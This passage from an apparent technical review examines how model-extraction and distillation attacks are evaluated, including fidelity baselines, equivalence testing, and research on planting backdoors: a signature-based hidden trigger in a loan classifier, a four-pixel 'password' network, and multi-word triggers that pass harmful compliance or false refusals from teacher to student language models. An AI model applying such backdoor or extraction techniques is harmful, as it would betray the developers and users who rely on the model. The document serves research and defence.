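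The training method can mislead in the same way. In some runs with a tenth of the photographs, Jagielski and colleagues also trained the network to predict how far an image had been rotated. This task needs no labels, so the network could learn from the remaining photographs too. Adding the task raised the ResNet-200 control from 84.96% to 86.29%, almost as much as the teacher's outputs had. Combining the task with the teacher's outputs gave 88.16%.

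The study gives a single figure for each setting, so it is hard to say how precise the small gains are. When the teacher returned only its five highest probabilities, the ResNet-50 copy trained on all photographs reached 94.87%, slightly more than with the full list. An attacker shouldn't benefit from knowing less, so differences of 0.2 or 0.3 points are probably chance. However, the gain from the teacher was positive in every pair of runs, so it is unlikely to be entirely due to chance.

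The control also had 1.3 million correct labels, which a real attacker may lack. It shows how much agreement the task alone produces, but the teacher's answers could still be useful to someone with no other labels, even if the gain over the control is small. The experiment did succeed when judged by accuracy. With a tenth of the photographs and the rotation exercise, the best copy reached 64.5% ordinary accuracy, compared with 62.5% for its control.

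### A weak baseline makes an attack look strong

A fair baseline has to be the best imitation that the same resources allow. Jagielski and colleagues showed how much this matters with MixMatch, a method of semi-supervised learning, which means training on a few labelled examples together with many unlabelled ones. The program guesses labels for the unlabelled images and trains on those guesses too. The attackers had all the teacher's training images but could ask for labels on only a few. Their teachers were 97.36% accurate on house numbers (SVHN) and 95.75% on CIFAR-10. Label agreement with the teacher was:

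| Dataset | Training method | 250 queries | 1,000 queries | 4,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Queried images only | 79.48% | 89.87% | 94.71% |
| SVHN | MixMatch | 96.38% | 97.45% | 97.61% |
| CIFAR-10 | Queried images only | 53.61% | 73.96% | 87.37% |
| CIFAR-10 | MixMatch | 88.79% | 91.39% | 93.99% |

On both datasets, MixMatch with 250 queries did better than plain training with 4,000. A new attack on the CIFAR-10 classifier that reached 70% agreement with 250 queries would be 16 percentage points above plain distillation but 19 below MixMatch.

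Most of this agreement comes from learning the task. In every cell, agreement is within one point of the copy's accuracy. The plain CIFAR-10 copy with 250 queries was 53.35% accurate. If its errors were independent of the teacher's and spread evenly over the classes, the copy and teacher would still agree on about 51% of images. A MixMatch model trained on 250 correct labels would show how much the teacher contributed, but the experiment did not include one.

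MixMatch helps less against commercial services. In tests by Liang and colleagues, it raised the copy's agreement with Microsoft's facial-expression classifier by an average of 1.1 points on one photo dataset and 1.4 on another, and with Amazon's by 5.9. On inputs altered to fool a model, it lowered agreement with Amazon's classifier from 18.6% to 15.7% at the largest query budget they compared. They suggest that MixMatch smooths the boundaries between classes, so the copy misses sharp bends in the teacher's boundaries.

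Liang and colleagues attribute the smaller gains partly to the models. The earlier study's CIFAR-10 network was a WideResNet-28-2, which is much deeper than the network with one fully connected layer that they describe. The supply of unlabelled images may explain more. Liang and colleagues paired each batch of queried images with an equally large unlabelled batch, while the earlier attackers had about 200 unlabelled CIFAR-10 images for every query at the smallest budget.

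Even the choice of optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, can change the result of a comparison. Liang and colleagues copied Amazon's service for judging the sentiment of a text by training RoBERTa, a language model, on the same film reviews with different optimisers. Agreement with the service was 42.9% with stochastic gradient descent, 74.7% with AdamW and 81.2% with Lion. Starting weights mattered as much. XLNet, another language model, reached 84.5% agreement when it started from publicly available weights and 36.4% from random ones.

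*Efficient and Effective Model Extraction* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) improved the baseline. With 50,000 queries, Knockoff Nets, an established attack, produced a copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 91.6% accurate. With the same queries, using a distillation temperature of 100 raised the copy's accuracy to 94.1%, and also spending most of the training on smaller, randomly cropped versions of the images raised it to 95.5%. An attack that reached 94% would therefore beat the original baseline but fall short of the improved one. The final copy was more accurate than its teacher (95.0%), so these figures measure how well the copies learned the task, not how closely they match the teacher.

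They present temperature scaling as new to attacks of this kind, but Jagielski and colleagues had already distilled from a teacher's probabilities at temperature 1.5. A more serious problem is that the data-free attack by Truong and colleagues reached only 40.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 20 million queries in the newer paper's tests, whereas Truong and colleagues had reported 88.1% with the same number of queries and a teacher of about the same accuracy. Different settings may explain the gap, but the claimed advantage of more than 50 points over that attack depends on the lower figure.

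Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) found in *Beyond Labeling Oracles* that having data from the teacher's distribution matters more than how the attacker picks queries. Many attacks implicitly assume the attacker has such data, so results that come from the data can be wrongly attributed to the query strategy.

Oliynyk and colleagues propose comparing two attacks only if both assume the same knowledge of the teacher's data, outputs and architecture. Four kinds of data, three kinds of output and either the same or a different architecture make 24 combinations. No combination appears in more than 11 of the 47 papers they reviewed, and a quarter appear in none. They also advise researchers to state whether a copy started from pretrained weights, which papers often leave out.

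### How much two runs of the same attack differ

Even a perfectly fair baseline varies from run to run. Jagielski and colleagues measured this variation on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. They assumed an unusually strong attacker, who knows every detail of the teacher's training. The attacker labels a dataset by querying the teacher and then trains copies on it, with the starting weights and the order of the batches either fixed to the teacher's or changed. They repeated each setting ten times and reported these rates of agreement:

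| Inputs | Same starting weights and batch order | Same batch order only | Same starting weights only | Both different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | 93.7% | 93.2% | 93.1% | 93.4% |
| Adversarial images | 73.6% | 65.4% | 65.3% | 67.1% |
| Uniform noise | 65.7% | 60.2% | 59.0% | 60.2% |

The researchers made the adversarial images by shifting the pixels of test images by up to 25 of 255 brightness levels, in the direction that most increases the teacher's error. In the uniform noise images, every pixel has a random value.

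Fixing only one source of randomness didn't improve agreement. Fixing both raised it by 0.3 points on test images and by about 6 points on the other two sets, but agreement was still far from 100%. Jagielski and colleagues attribute the remaining randomness to the graphics processor, which can add the same numbers in a different order each time. This changes the rounding, and training can amplify the tiny differences into different weights.

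The models disagree mostly on unusual images. Jagielski and colleagues ranked the test images by how typical they are of their class and compared the labels given by 90 models from the experiment. Under the two rankings that worked best, nearly all the models gave the same label for roughly the most typical half of the images. A test set made up of typical images would therefore hide most of the variation between models.

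The paper concludes that even an attacker with the teacher's exact training set can't exceed about 93.4% fidelity. This conclusion depends on what the figures compare, which the paper leaves unclear. The method description refers to agreement among the ten copies, but the results caption refers to fidelity to the teacher.

If the figures compare copies with one another, the limit is higher than 93.4%. Wherever two copies give different labels, at least one of them must differ from the teacher:

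Pr[g₁ ≠ f] + Pr[g₂ ≠ f] ≥ Pr[g₁ ≠ g₂]

Here f is the teacher, and g₁ and g₂ are the copies. If the copies disagree on 6.6% of images, they differ from the teacher on an average of at least 3.3%, so their average fidelity can be as high as 96.7%.

If the figures instead compare each copy with the teacher, the experiment doesn't isolate the processor's effect. A copy trains on the teacher's answers rather than the correct labels the teacher learned from, so the two would diverge even on a perfectly repeatable machine.

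The models in this experiment were about 90% accurate. Two such models with independent errors would agree on about 81% of the images, so 93% agreement is well above chance. But the experiment has no control trained on correct labels and no student of a second teacher, so we can't tell how much of the 12-point difference comes from this teacher.

### Students with the same architecture as their teacher

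Stanton and colleagues asked why distilled students fall short of their teachers. They mostly used self-distillation, in which the student has the same architecture as the teacher and so could match it perfectly by having the same weights. They also left the correct labels out of the loss, so the loss did not reward the student for correcting the teacher's mistakes.

In their first experiment, the teacher was LeNet-5, a small network for recognising handwritten digits. They trained it on only 200 MNIST images so that it would make plenty of mistakes, and its accuracy was 84 to 86%. They then distilled it with all 60,000 MNIST training images and up to 697,932 more from EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten characters. With enough of these, the student and teacher agreed on over 99% of test images.

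This is strong evidence of copying, because the teacher was wrong so often. To agree with an 85% accurate teacher 99% of the time, the student has to repeat at least 14 of every 15 mistakes the teacher makes.

The same approach failed with a larger network on a harder task. The teacher and student were both ResNet-56, a 56-layer image classifier, and the task was CIFAR-100. Stanton and colleagues added artificial images from a generator to the transfer set. The student agreed with the teacher on more test images as the transfer set grew, but agreement stayed below 80%. With a small transfer set, the student was more accurate than the teacher, and its accuracy fell towards the teacher's as agreement rose.

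They considered several explanations. The student's size can't be the main one when both networks are identical. When the teacher was an ensemble, doubling the depth of the student raised agreement by only two or three points. The result also wasn't peculiar to one type of network or one dataset. Agreement stayed at or below 85% with VGG, an older design of image classifier, and other data gave similar results:

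| Task | Networks in the teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Agreement | Mean KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 1 | 74.8% | 75.3% | 85.5% | 0.217 |
| ImageNet photographs | 5 | 76.7% | 75.6% | 88.4% | 0.142 |
| IMDB film reviews | 1 | 79.4% | 80.4% | 86.5% | 0.124 |
| IMDB film reviews | 5 | 82.2% | 81.2% | 90.8% | 0.052 |

Students matched an ensemble teacher more closely than a single-network teacher. Stanton and colleagues suggest that averaging several networks smooths the probabilities of unlikely classes, which makes them easier to imitate.

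Students might match the teacher on the transfer set but differ elsewhere because the set has too little data, or the wrong data, to determine the right function. To test this, Stanton and colleagues distilled an ensemble of five ResNet-56 networks with many kinds of altered and artificial images. The best method, blending pairs of images, gave 86% agreement at temperature 4, compared with 84.5% for ordinary flips and crops at the same temperature. Random noise and photographs of house numbers made the students worse.

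In these tests, students of a different teacher often matched the ensemble nearly as well as its own students did. Much of the 84 to 86% therefore comes from what any well-trained student would learn about CIFAR-100.

They also tested whether reusing the teacher's training images hurts distillation. They split the CIFAR-100 training set into halves, trained the teacher on one half, and distilled students on the same half, the other half, or both. Students distilled on the unseen half matched the teacher better but were less accurate than those distilled on the teacher's half. Using both halves worked best, but the highest agreement was only about 85%.

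**Failure to solve the training problem.** The other possibility, which turned out to be the larger problem, is that students don't match the teacher even on the images they train on. With 50,000 artificial images, a ResNet-56 student agreed with a teacher of the same architecture on 95% of its own training data. Combining rotation, vertical flips and recolouring lowered that agreement to 60%. Yet training on these heavily altered images led to better agreement on the test set than some gentler alterations did. More varied data gives the student more information about the teacher but also makes the teacher harder to match.

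Longer training helped only a little. For a smaller network, ResNet-20, agreement on the training data was 79.0% after 300 passes through the data and 83.3% after 5,000. Developers normally stop after 100 to 500 passes. Switching the optimiser to Adam made the match worse.

Stanton and colleagues then started the student partway between random weights and the teacher's final weights:

θ_start = λ θ_teacher + (1 − λ) θ_random

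At λ = 0.25 or less, training ended in a poor solution that disagreed substantially with the teacher. At λ = 0.375, agreement jumped to nearly 100%. A good solution therefore exists, but gradient descent finds it only when it starts close enough to the teacher.

Starting from the teacher's *initial* weights does not put a student close enough to the teacher to improve agreement. Over ten trials, students that started this way agreed with the teacher on 77.1% of test images, compared with 77.2% for students that started from random weights. Sharing only the starting weights also brought no benefit in the Fashion-MNIST experiment.

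An ordinary attacker can't start near the teacher's final weights. But many developers fine-tune public models, and an attacker who starts from the same public weights might be much closer to the teacher than a randomly initialised student would be. Stanton and colleagues didn't test this case, so their results on randomly initialised students may underestimate what such an attacker can achieve through distillation.

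### Is 93% a general ceiling?

The evidence doesn't support a general ceiling of 93%. LeNet-5 students exceeded 99%, and the MixMatch copies of the SVHN classifier reached 97.6% with 4,000 queries. But students of a single ResNet-56 teacher stayed below 80% on CIFAR-100, and the best students of a five-network ensemble reached only 86%. How closely a student can match its teacher depends on the task, the network, the transfer set and the training method.

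The figure isn't even a firm limit for Fashion-MNIST. In a later experiment in the same paper, a distilled copy reached 95% fidelity on this dataset without the teacher's gradients and 96.5% with gradient matching, which trains the copy to respond to small changes in the input as the teacher does. Gradient matching requires the teacher's gradients, which an ordinary prediction service doesn't return. Jagielski and colleagues call these experiments preliminary.

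To get a baseline for an extraction attack, the evaluator has to distil the teacher in question several times with different seeds, then check whether the attack's result lies outside the range of those runs. A published figure from another setting can't replace this baseline, because what counts as high agreement depends on the model and dataset. Agreement of 95% would be remarkable for ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100 but disappointing for LeNet-5 on MNIST.

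### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies use controls more often. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) compares distilled students with independent controls and with students that learn from a random signal instead of a teacher. In one setting with augmented images, distillation raised label agreement with the teacher by 6.0 percentage points over the controls and lowered the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on KL divergence, by 0.030.

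Those gains were substantially larger with augmentation than without it. The study links them to the teacher's errors, which give a student more to copy than correct answers do. However, the students with the random signal had the highest accuracy. Distillation can therefore improve accuracy without transferring anything from the teacher, and only comparing the student's outputs with the teacher's can show whether anything was transferred.

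*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) measures how often a student's labels agree with its teacher's, then subtracts a baseline, which is the teacher's agreement with a student trained on the same amount of correctly labeled data. In self-distillation on small datasets, students with more of this excess agreement also gained more accuracy. Total agreement was always below 100%, as it was in most of Stanton and colleagues' experiments.

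For language models, the link between fidelity and performance seems weaker. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found no statistically significant correlation between students' performance and how well they matched their teachers. It measured the match by comparing their written answers, using BLEU and a comparison of sentence meanings, so its results aren't directly comparable with label agreement. Still, a distilled language model's benchmark score is evidently a poor guide to its fidelity. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that developers should stop treating a retained score as the default evidence of successful distillation and report which of the teacher's properties the student has lost.

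### A theoretical limit for random networks

Jagielski and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect poor fidelity from imitation. It concerns statistical-query learning, in which the learner never sees individual examples. Instead, the learner chooses a function ψ of an input and its label, and receives a value v close to the average of that function over all inputs:

| E[ ψ(x, f(x)) ] − v | ≤ τ

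where τ is the permitted error. Gradient descent roughly fits this description, because each update depends on an average over a batch of examples. Most methods of training a copy on the teacher's answers are therefore subject to the limits of statistical-query learning.

*On the Learnability of Deep Random Networks* (2019) proves that for networks with random weights, learnability in this sense falls exponentially with depth, because each random layer makes the activations for different inputs less alike. The angle between the activations for two inputs moves towards a right angle as they pass through the layers, and after many layers even similar inputs have almost unrelated outputs. The labels then resemble coin tosses, and any average the learner queries is nearly the same whichever network produced them, so answers with an error of up to τ reveal almost nothing about the network.

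The original proof covers only neurons that output the sign of their total. *A Deep Conditioning Treatment of Neural Networks* (2020) extends it to more general activation functions, provided the layers are wide enough. For a network of depth L, the number of queries must be at least e^Ω(L), which means that it grows at least exponentially with L. (Jagielski and colleagues write exp(O(h)) for depth h, but that notation normally expresses an upper limit, and the theorem is about a lower one.)

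Both proofs concern networks with random weights, but a teacher worth copying has trained weights. A useful classifier gives similar labels to similar images, which a deep random network doesn't do. Developers also usually train the teacher by gradient descent, so we know that gradient descent can learn the task. Reproducing the teacher's particular mistakes could still be hard, but the theorem doesn't establish that. The experiments in the 2019 paper also used random networks, and standard training could learn the shallow ones but not the deep ones.

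The theorem also doesn't apply to attacks that use individual answers instead of averages. Jagielski and colleagues' direct attack on networks with one hidden layer looks for an input at which a single ReLU neuron switches on, and compares how the output changes on either side. Averaging over many inputs would blur that difference. On small digit classifiers, the resulting copies gave the teacher's label on all 10,000 test images. An attack needs this kind of advantage over imitation to support a claim that it recovered the teacher's structure.

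## Agreement on tested inputs and agreement on all inputs

Jagielski and colleagues' directly extracted copies matched their teachers on 10,000 test images, a tiny sample of all possible inputs. Each image has 784 pixels with 256 possible brightness levels, so about 10^1888 images are possible. What we can infer about the untested images from a perfect score on these 10,000 depends on how the evaluator chose the test images and on how a copy could still differ from its teacher on the untested ones.

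### Equivalence with exceptions

Functional equivalence requires identical outputs on every input, and rounding alone is enough to break it. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, therefore defined a version with two tolerances. A teacher f and a copy g are (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs S if

Pr[ |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ, with x drawn from S

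Here ε is the largest difference between outputs that counts as a match, and δ is the largest share of inputs on which the difference may exceed ε. The definition applies to networks that output a single number. If a classifier's logits are all within ε of its teacher's, the two give the same label wherever the teacher's top two logits differ by more than 2ε.

The limit on error applies to every input if δ = 0, but if δ is positive, however small, the copy's output on the exempt inputs could be anything. For 784-pixel images, δ = 10⁻⁹ allows about 10^1879 exempt inputs.

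Carlini and colleagues reported both kinds of figure for the same copies:

| Layer sizes | Extraction method | ε at δ = 10⁻⁹ | ε at δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784-128-1 | Carlini and colleagues | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | Carlini and colleagues | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10-10-10-1 | Rolnick and Körding | 0.0008 | 0.095 |

The first ε is the largest error the researchers found among a billion random inputs, and the second is a calculated upper bound on the error for all inputs. For the 40-20-10-10-1 network, the bound is about 300 times the largest error in the sample. Either some rare inputs have much larger errors than any in the sample, or the bound is loose.

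Both figures depend on S. The paper describes S in one place as the cube where every input lies between 0 and 1, and in another as a ball around the origin with a radius equal to the number of inputs. With 784 inputs, the cube fills less than one part in 10^1600 of the ball. A bound that holds throughout the ball also holds in the cube, but a billion points drawn uniformly from the ball would almost certainly include no valid image.

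Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Deep*, replaced the absolute error with a relative one:

|(g(x) − f(x)) / f(x)| ≤ ε

This makes ε comparable between networks with large and small outputs. An error of 0.01 is 1% of an output of 1, but only 0.001% of an output of 1,000. But the condition becomes extremely strict where the teacher's output is close to zero, and has no meaning where the output is exactly zero.

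Liu and colleagues extracted two image networks, each with eight hidden layers of eight neurons, and reported ε = 3.64 × 10⁻⁴ with δ = 0.26 for one and ε = 2.96 × 10⁻⁵ with δ = 0.25 for the other. The first copy is within 0.04% of its teacher on 74% of inputs, with no limit on its error for the other 26%. The attack recovered 99.90% of the weights that could affect the first network's output, but one of the missing weights was in use on 23% of inputs. The set S was a box extending 1,000 units from the origin in every direction, so these percentages don't measure how closely the copy matches its teacher on photographs.

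### What a test without disagreements supports

Suppose two models give different labels on a share d of some distribution of inputs. The chance that n independent draws from it contain no disagreement is

(1 − d)^n

If a copy disagrees with its teacher on 0.03% of inputs, a test on 10,000 random inputs has about a 5% chance of finding no disagreement. An evaluator who finds none can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true disagreement rate is below about 0.03%. For a test on n random inputs, the limit is roughly 3/n.

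A rate of 0.03% allows 300 disagreements in a million queries, and these may be spread unevenly. If one rare kind of image makes up 0.005% of the distribution, the copy could mislabel every image of that kind and still have a 61% chance of passing the test.

By the same rule, testing a billion random inputs gives 95% confidence that at most a fraction δ = 3 × 10⁻⁹ of all inputs have an error larger than the largest one found. For the δ = 10⁻⁹ in Carlini and colleagues' table, the confidence is only 63%.

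The calculation assumes that the evaluator drew the inputs independently and didn't use them to train or select the copy. Frames from one video resemble each other, so 10,000 of them provide much less evidence than 10,000 separate photographs. The limit also applies only to the distribution that the inputs came from. A test on photographs of handwritten digits gives no limit for typed digits, however many handwritten digits it includes.

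### A network with a hidden region

Jagielski and colleagues showed that a network can hide a difference where random testing has almost no chance of finding it. Their construction starts with three ReLU neurons that respond to a single value v of one pixel:

B(x) = ReLU(x − (v − 1)) + ReLU(x − (v + 1)) − 2 ReLU(x − v)

Take v = 200. At x = 200, the three terms are 1, 0 and 0, so B = 1. At x = 201 they are 2, 0 and −2, so B = 0, and B is also 0 at every other whole number. The network applies this to k different pixels, each with its own chosen value, and combines the results in one more neuron:

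f(x) = ReLU( B₁ + B₂ + … + B_k − (k − 1) )

The output is 1 if all k pixels have their chosen values. If even one pixel differs, the sum is at most k − 1 and the output is 0. (In the paper's own version, each B reaches only ½, so for two or more pixels the output would be zero everywhere. Doubling each B fixes this.)

If every pixel has p possible values, the network is non-zero on a share p^(−k) of inputs. For 8-bit pixels and k = 4, that is one input in about 4.3 billion (256⁴). The network needs only 12 neurons in its first hidden layer to do this. A copy that always outputs 0 would match it on every other input. A test with 10,000 random images has about one chance in 430,000 of exposing the difference, and a test with a billion would fail to do so 79% of the time.

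The construction also limits what an attacker can learn from queries. There are p^k such networks, one for each combination of pixel values, and an answer of 0 rules out only one of them. In the worst case, the attacker therefore needs about p^k queries, however they choose them. With eight pixels instead of four, this is about 1.8 × 10^19 queries.

Someone who can read the weights would find the hidden region easily, since the first layer's biases contain the chosen pixel values. The theorem doesn't imply that ordinary training produces such regions. But someone could deliberately create one by multiplying the output by a large number and adding it to one logit of a normal classifier. The classifier would then work as before, except that setting four pixels to the chosen values would make it give a particular label.

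### Comparing two networks with known weights

Testing whether two networks are equivalent is hard in general, even with the weights of both. Jagielski and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every case of such a problem without the running time growing enormously with the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

Their proof uses the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. One network always outputs 0. The other has one input for each number, which is 1 if the number is selected and 0 if it isn't. Its weights are the listed numbers, so its neurons receive the sum of the selected numbers. Three ReLUs like those above then produce a non-zero output only if this sum equals the target.

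For example, take the numbers 4, 7, 9 and 15. If the target is 22, the two networks differ on one of the 16 possible inputs, the one that selects 7 and 15. If the target is 21, no selection adds up to it and the networks are equivalent. A fast test of equivalence that worked for all networks would therefore also solve every subset-sum problem quickly. It is easy to check 16 selections by hand, but a list of 100 numbers has about 10^30 selections.

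NP-hardness concerns the hardest cases. Many pairs of networks are easy to compare, such as when one is the other with its neurons reordered, or when the two clearly disagree on the first input tried. NP-hardness also doesn't rule out methods that work on small networks, or methods that give an upper bound on the difference without finding its exact size. Carlini and colleagues note that even approximating the largest difference is NP-hard, but they still calculated bounds for most of the copies in their study.

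### Backdoors no test can find

A backdoor is a hidden rule that changes a model's behaviour when the input contains a particular trigger. The four-pixel password is a crude example, because anyone who reads the weights can find it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that backdoors can be much harder to find.

In one hypothetical example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants to be able to get any application approved, so it builds a backdoor from a digital signature scheme. In such a scheme, a secret key signs messages and a public key checks signatures, and it is infeasible to forge a signature without the secret key. The classifier treats a small part of each application, such as the last digits of the requested amount, as a possible signature on the rest. It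 checks the signature alongside its normal calculation, and a valid signature overrides the normal decision.

Without the secret key, no efficient procedure can find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original, even given a full description of the backdoored classifier. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on this assumption.

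Suppose the backdoored classifier is the teacher and the original is the copy. They would agree on every input that an evaluator without the key could produce in practice, by sampling or by search. Someone with the key could still change the teacher's decision on any application by altering a few digits, but the same alteration would not change the copy's decision.

In this construction, someone who inspects the weights might still notice that the network contains a procedure for checking signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues' other constructions hide the backdoor even from someone with all the weights and training data, but they cover a much narrower class of models. These models are networks with one hidden layer whose incoming weights are random, and training adjusts only the output layer. Here the company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the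 random numbers.

For hidden neurons that use a cosine function, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. For ReLU neurons, it assumes that sparse PCA, the problem of detecting a faint pattern in a few of many noisy variables, is hard. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor could survive if gradient descent then trained all the weights, as it does in most networks.

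### Do backdoors pass from teacher to student?

A student can't learn the signature backdoor from ordinary queries, because a developer without the key would get the same answers as from the clean model. The backdoors researchers have planted in language models are less well hidden, and some do pass to students.

*Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) first tested six existing backdoors that make Llama 2 chat models comply with harmful requests. Each student was trained to match its teacher's probabilities on Alpaca, a public collection of instructions. With the trigger present, the teachers gave harmful answers to 10% to 93% of harmful requests, but no student did so for more than 6%. The triggers used rare words that occurred in about 1% of the Alpaca instructions, so the training data contained almost no sign of the backdoor.

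They then designed triggers that would survive distillation. Each consists of several words that are common individually but rarely occur together. A single trigger word doesn't set off the backdoor, but it slightly raises the teacher's probability for the backdoored behaviour. A student that learns to match these probabilities gradually learns to associate the words with that behaviour. When De Muri and colleagues removed the prompts containing any of the trigger words and then put them back in stages, the student's backdoor grew stronger at each stage.

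In one test, the backdoor made the teacher answer in French. A Llama 2 student answered in French 62.8% of the time with the trigger and 1.9% without it. In tests with harmful requests, a Qwen student gave harmful answers 63.3% of the time with the trigger and 45.3% without it. The student had lost much of its safety training, so the trigger accounts for only part of the 63.3%.

The kind of answers that a student learns from matters too. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, gave teachers a backdoor that makes them refuse harmless requests, and trained students on 3,000 ordinary prompts from a public dataset. Some students learned from the teacher's written answers and others from its probabilities for the 1,000 likeliest tokens at each position. With a trigger of the kind De Muri and colleagues designed, the teachers refused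 at least 99% of requests, and the students refused:

| Student | Before distillation | Trained on written answers | Trained on probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0% | 3.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Gemma-4B | 1.5% | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma-2B | 1.5% | 0.0% | 56.5% |

Training on the teacher's written answers hardly passed on the backdoor. The students, including those trained on number sequences the teacher had written, had an average refusal rate of 1.72% across four triggers, compared with 2.19% before distillation. An attacker who sees only a chatbot's text would therefore probably get a copy without this kind of backdoor. The copy would be safer than its teacher but less faithful to it, and comparing the two on ordinary prompts would not reveal the difference.

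Mansurov and colleagues describe De Muri's negative result as being about training on text, but De Muri's students had also learned from probabilities, so the two studies' results for rare triggers differ. With the invented word "BadMagic" as the trigger, training on probabilities raised the Gemma-4B student's refusal rate from 4.0% to 41.5%. The reason for the difference is unclear because the studies used different models and different backdoored behaviours, and most of the 2026 results come from a single training run each.

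A scoring method can also miss a backdoor. The teachers had learned one fixed refusal sentence, and a search for that exact sentence found it in none of the students' answers. The students were refusing in different words, and only a second language model, used as a judge, detected these refusals.

A copy can also have a backdoor that its teacher lacks. Ma (2025), in *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, added images to a student's transfer set. Each contained a trigger and had been altered so that the clean teacher gave it the label the attacker wanted. The student learned to connect the trigger with that label but remained competitive with normal students on clean images.

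### Four ways to widen the test

The simplest extension is to repeat the comparison on **shifted data**, inputs from a different distribution. Jagielski and colleagues' Fashion-MNIST models agreed on about 93% of test images but only about 60% of random noise. Each new distribution has its own 3/n limit, so the evaluator has to decide in advance which ones matter. Noise is easy to generate, but a large disagreement on it may have no practical effect if nobody sends noise to the model.

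**Adversarial transfer** tests inputs close to ordinary ones. The evaluator alters images slightly until the copy mislabels them, then checks whether they fool the teacher too. Jagielski and colleagues ran this test on their directly extracted copies, using 20 rounds of small changes that moved each pixel by at most 10% of its range for handwritten digits and 3% for CIFAR-10 photographs. For every copy, the attack also fooled the teacher 100% of the time.

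We would expect this result if the copies were equivalent to their teachers apart from rounding errors, but it is weaker evidence of equivalence than it sounds. Adversarial images often transfer between models trained independently on the same task, so the evaluator needs to compare the copies' transfer rate with that of an independent control. The CIFAR-10 teachers were also only 29% to 46% accurate, and weak classifiers are easy to fool. Finally, the test covers only small changes to ordinary images and would almost certainly miss a four-pixel password.

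An evaluator can also search for disagreements directly by adjusting an input step by step to increase the difference between the two models' outputs. The generator in Truong and colleagues' data-free attack worked this way, and their copy's 88.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is indirect evidence that the generator kept finding useful disagreements.

A single disagreement disproves equivalence, and a guided search can find one much faster than random sampling. A search that finds none is much weaker evidence of equivalence, and the 3/n limit doesn't apply because the inputs aren't random draws. The search also needs outputs that change gradually as it approaches a disagreement. The hidden-region network outputs exactly 0 until all k pixels are right, so its gradient can't guide the search. Without the key, no efficient search can find a disagreement caused by the signature backdoor.

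**Formal verification** proves a limit on the difference between two networks' outputs that holds for every input in a stated set. One of the two methods Carlini and colleagues used represents both networks as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear equations and inequalities with a yes-or-no variable for whether each ReLU is on. A solver then searches for the input where the outputs differ most, and its answer is accurate to within 10⁻¹⁰. Each additional ReLU can double the number of combinations to check, so this method works only for small networks.

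For larger networks, they matched up the neurons of teacher and copy, compared their weights, and calculated how far the differences could grow from layer to layer. This method is quick, but the matching failed for some copies whose error was below 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ on all but a billionth of inputs. These failures suggest that networks can be nearly equivalent in ways that reordering and rescaling neurons don't explain.

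The printed formula for this second method is also wrong, because it omits the error that wrong weights cause when a layer's input is correct. It limits the error leaving a layer to the weight difference times the error entering it, plus the bias difference. If a neuron's weight is 2.1 instead of 2 and its input is exactly 10, its total is off by 1, but the formula gives 0. Any δ = 0 figures that Carlini and colleagues calculated with the formula as printed are therefore not valid bounds.

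Of these four tests, only verification can establish agreement on untested inputs. It requires the weights of both models, so a company that suspects a rival of copying its model would need the rival's cooperation or a court order to use it.

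## Close outputs with different final-layer representations

Even a proof that two models always give nearly the same outputs doesn't show that they compute them in the same way. Between input and output, a network produces a series of internal vectors, or representations, and some people want a copy to share these too. For example, a linear probe estimates some property of the input from a weighted sum of the numbers in a representation, and a developer who has trained one on the teacher may hope to use it on the student.

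Mathematical results show that if two models have exactly equal output probabilities and meet a condition explained below, their last representations before the output are the same apart from a linear change of coordinates. If the probabilities are only close in KL divergence, these representations can be very different.

### Embeddings and unembeddings

Most classifiers and language models end with the same calculation. The network turns an input x into a vector f(x) of m numbers, the embedding. It also has a vector g(y) of the same length for every label y, the unembedding. The logit for a label is the dot product of the two vectors, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

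p(y | x) = exp( f(x)·g(y) ) / Σ_j exp( f(x)·g(j) )

In a language model, the input is the text so far and the labels are tokens. (Here f and g are vectors, no longer the teacher and the copy, and a prime, as in f′ and g′, marks the copy's versions.)

Suppose an embedding is (1, 2) and an unembedding is (3, 1), so the logit is 1×3 + 2×1 = 5. If we double the first number in every embedding and halve the first number in every unembedding, these vectors become (2, 2) and (1.5, 1), and the logit is still 2×1.5 + 2×1 = 5. The same works for any invertible matrix A. If the copy has

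f′(x) = A f(x) and g′(y) = (Aᵀ)⁻¹ g(y)

then all its logits equal the teacher's. Two such models are linearly equivalent, and nobody can tell them apart from their outputs.

### When equal outputs determine the embeddings

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* that models with equal outputs are linearly equivalent if they satisfy a condition called diversity. Diversity requires that the embeddings and the differences between unembeddings each span all m dimensions. The model therefore needs at least m + 1 labels.

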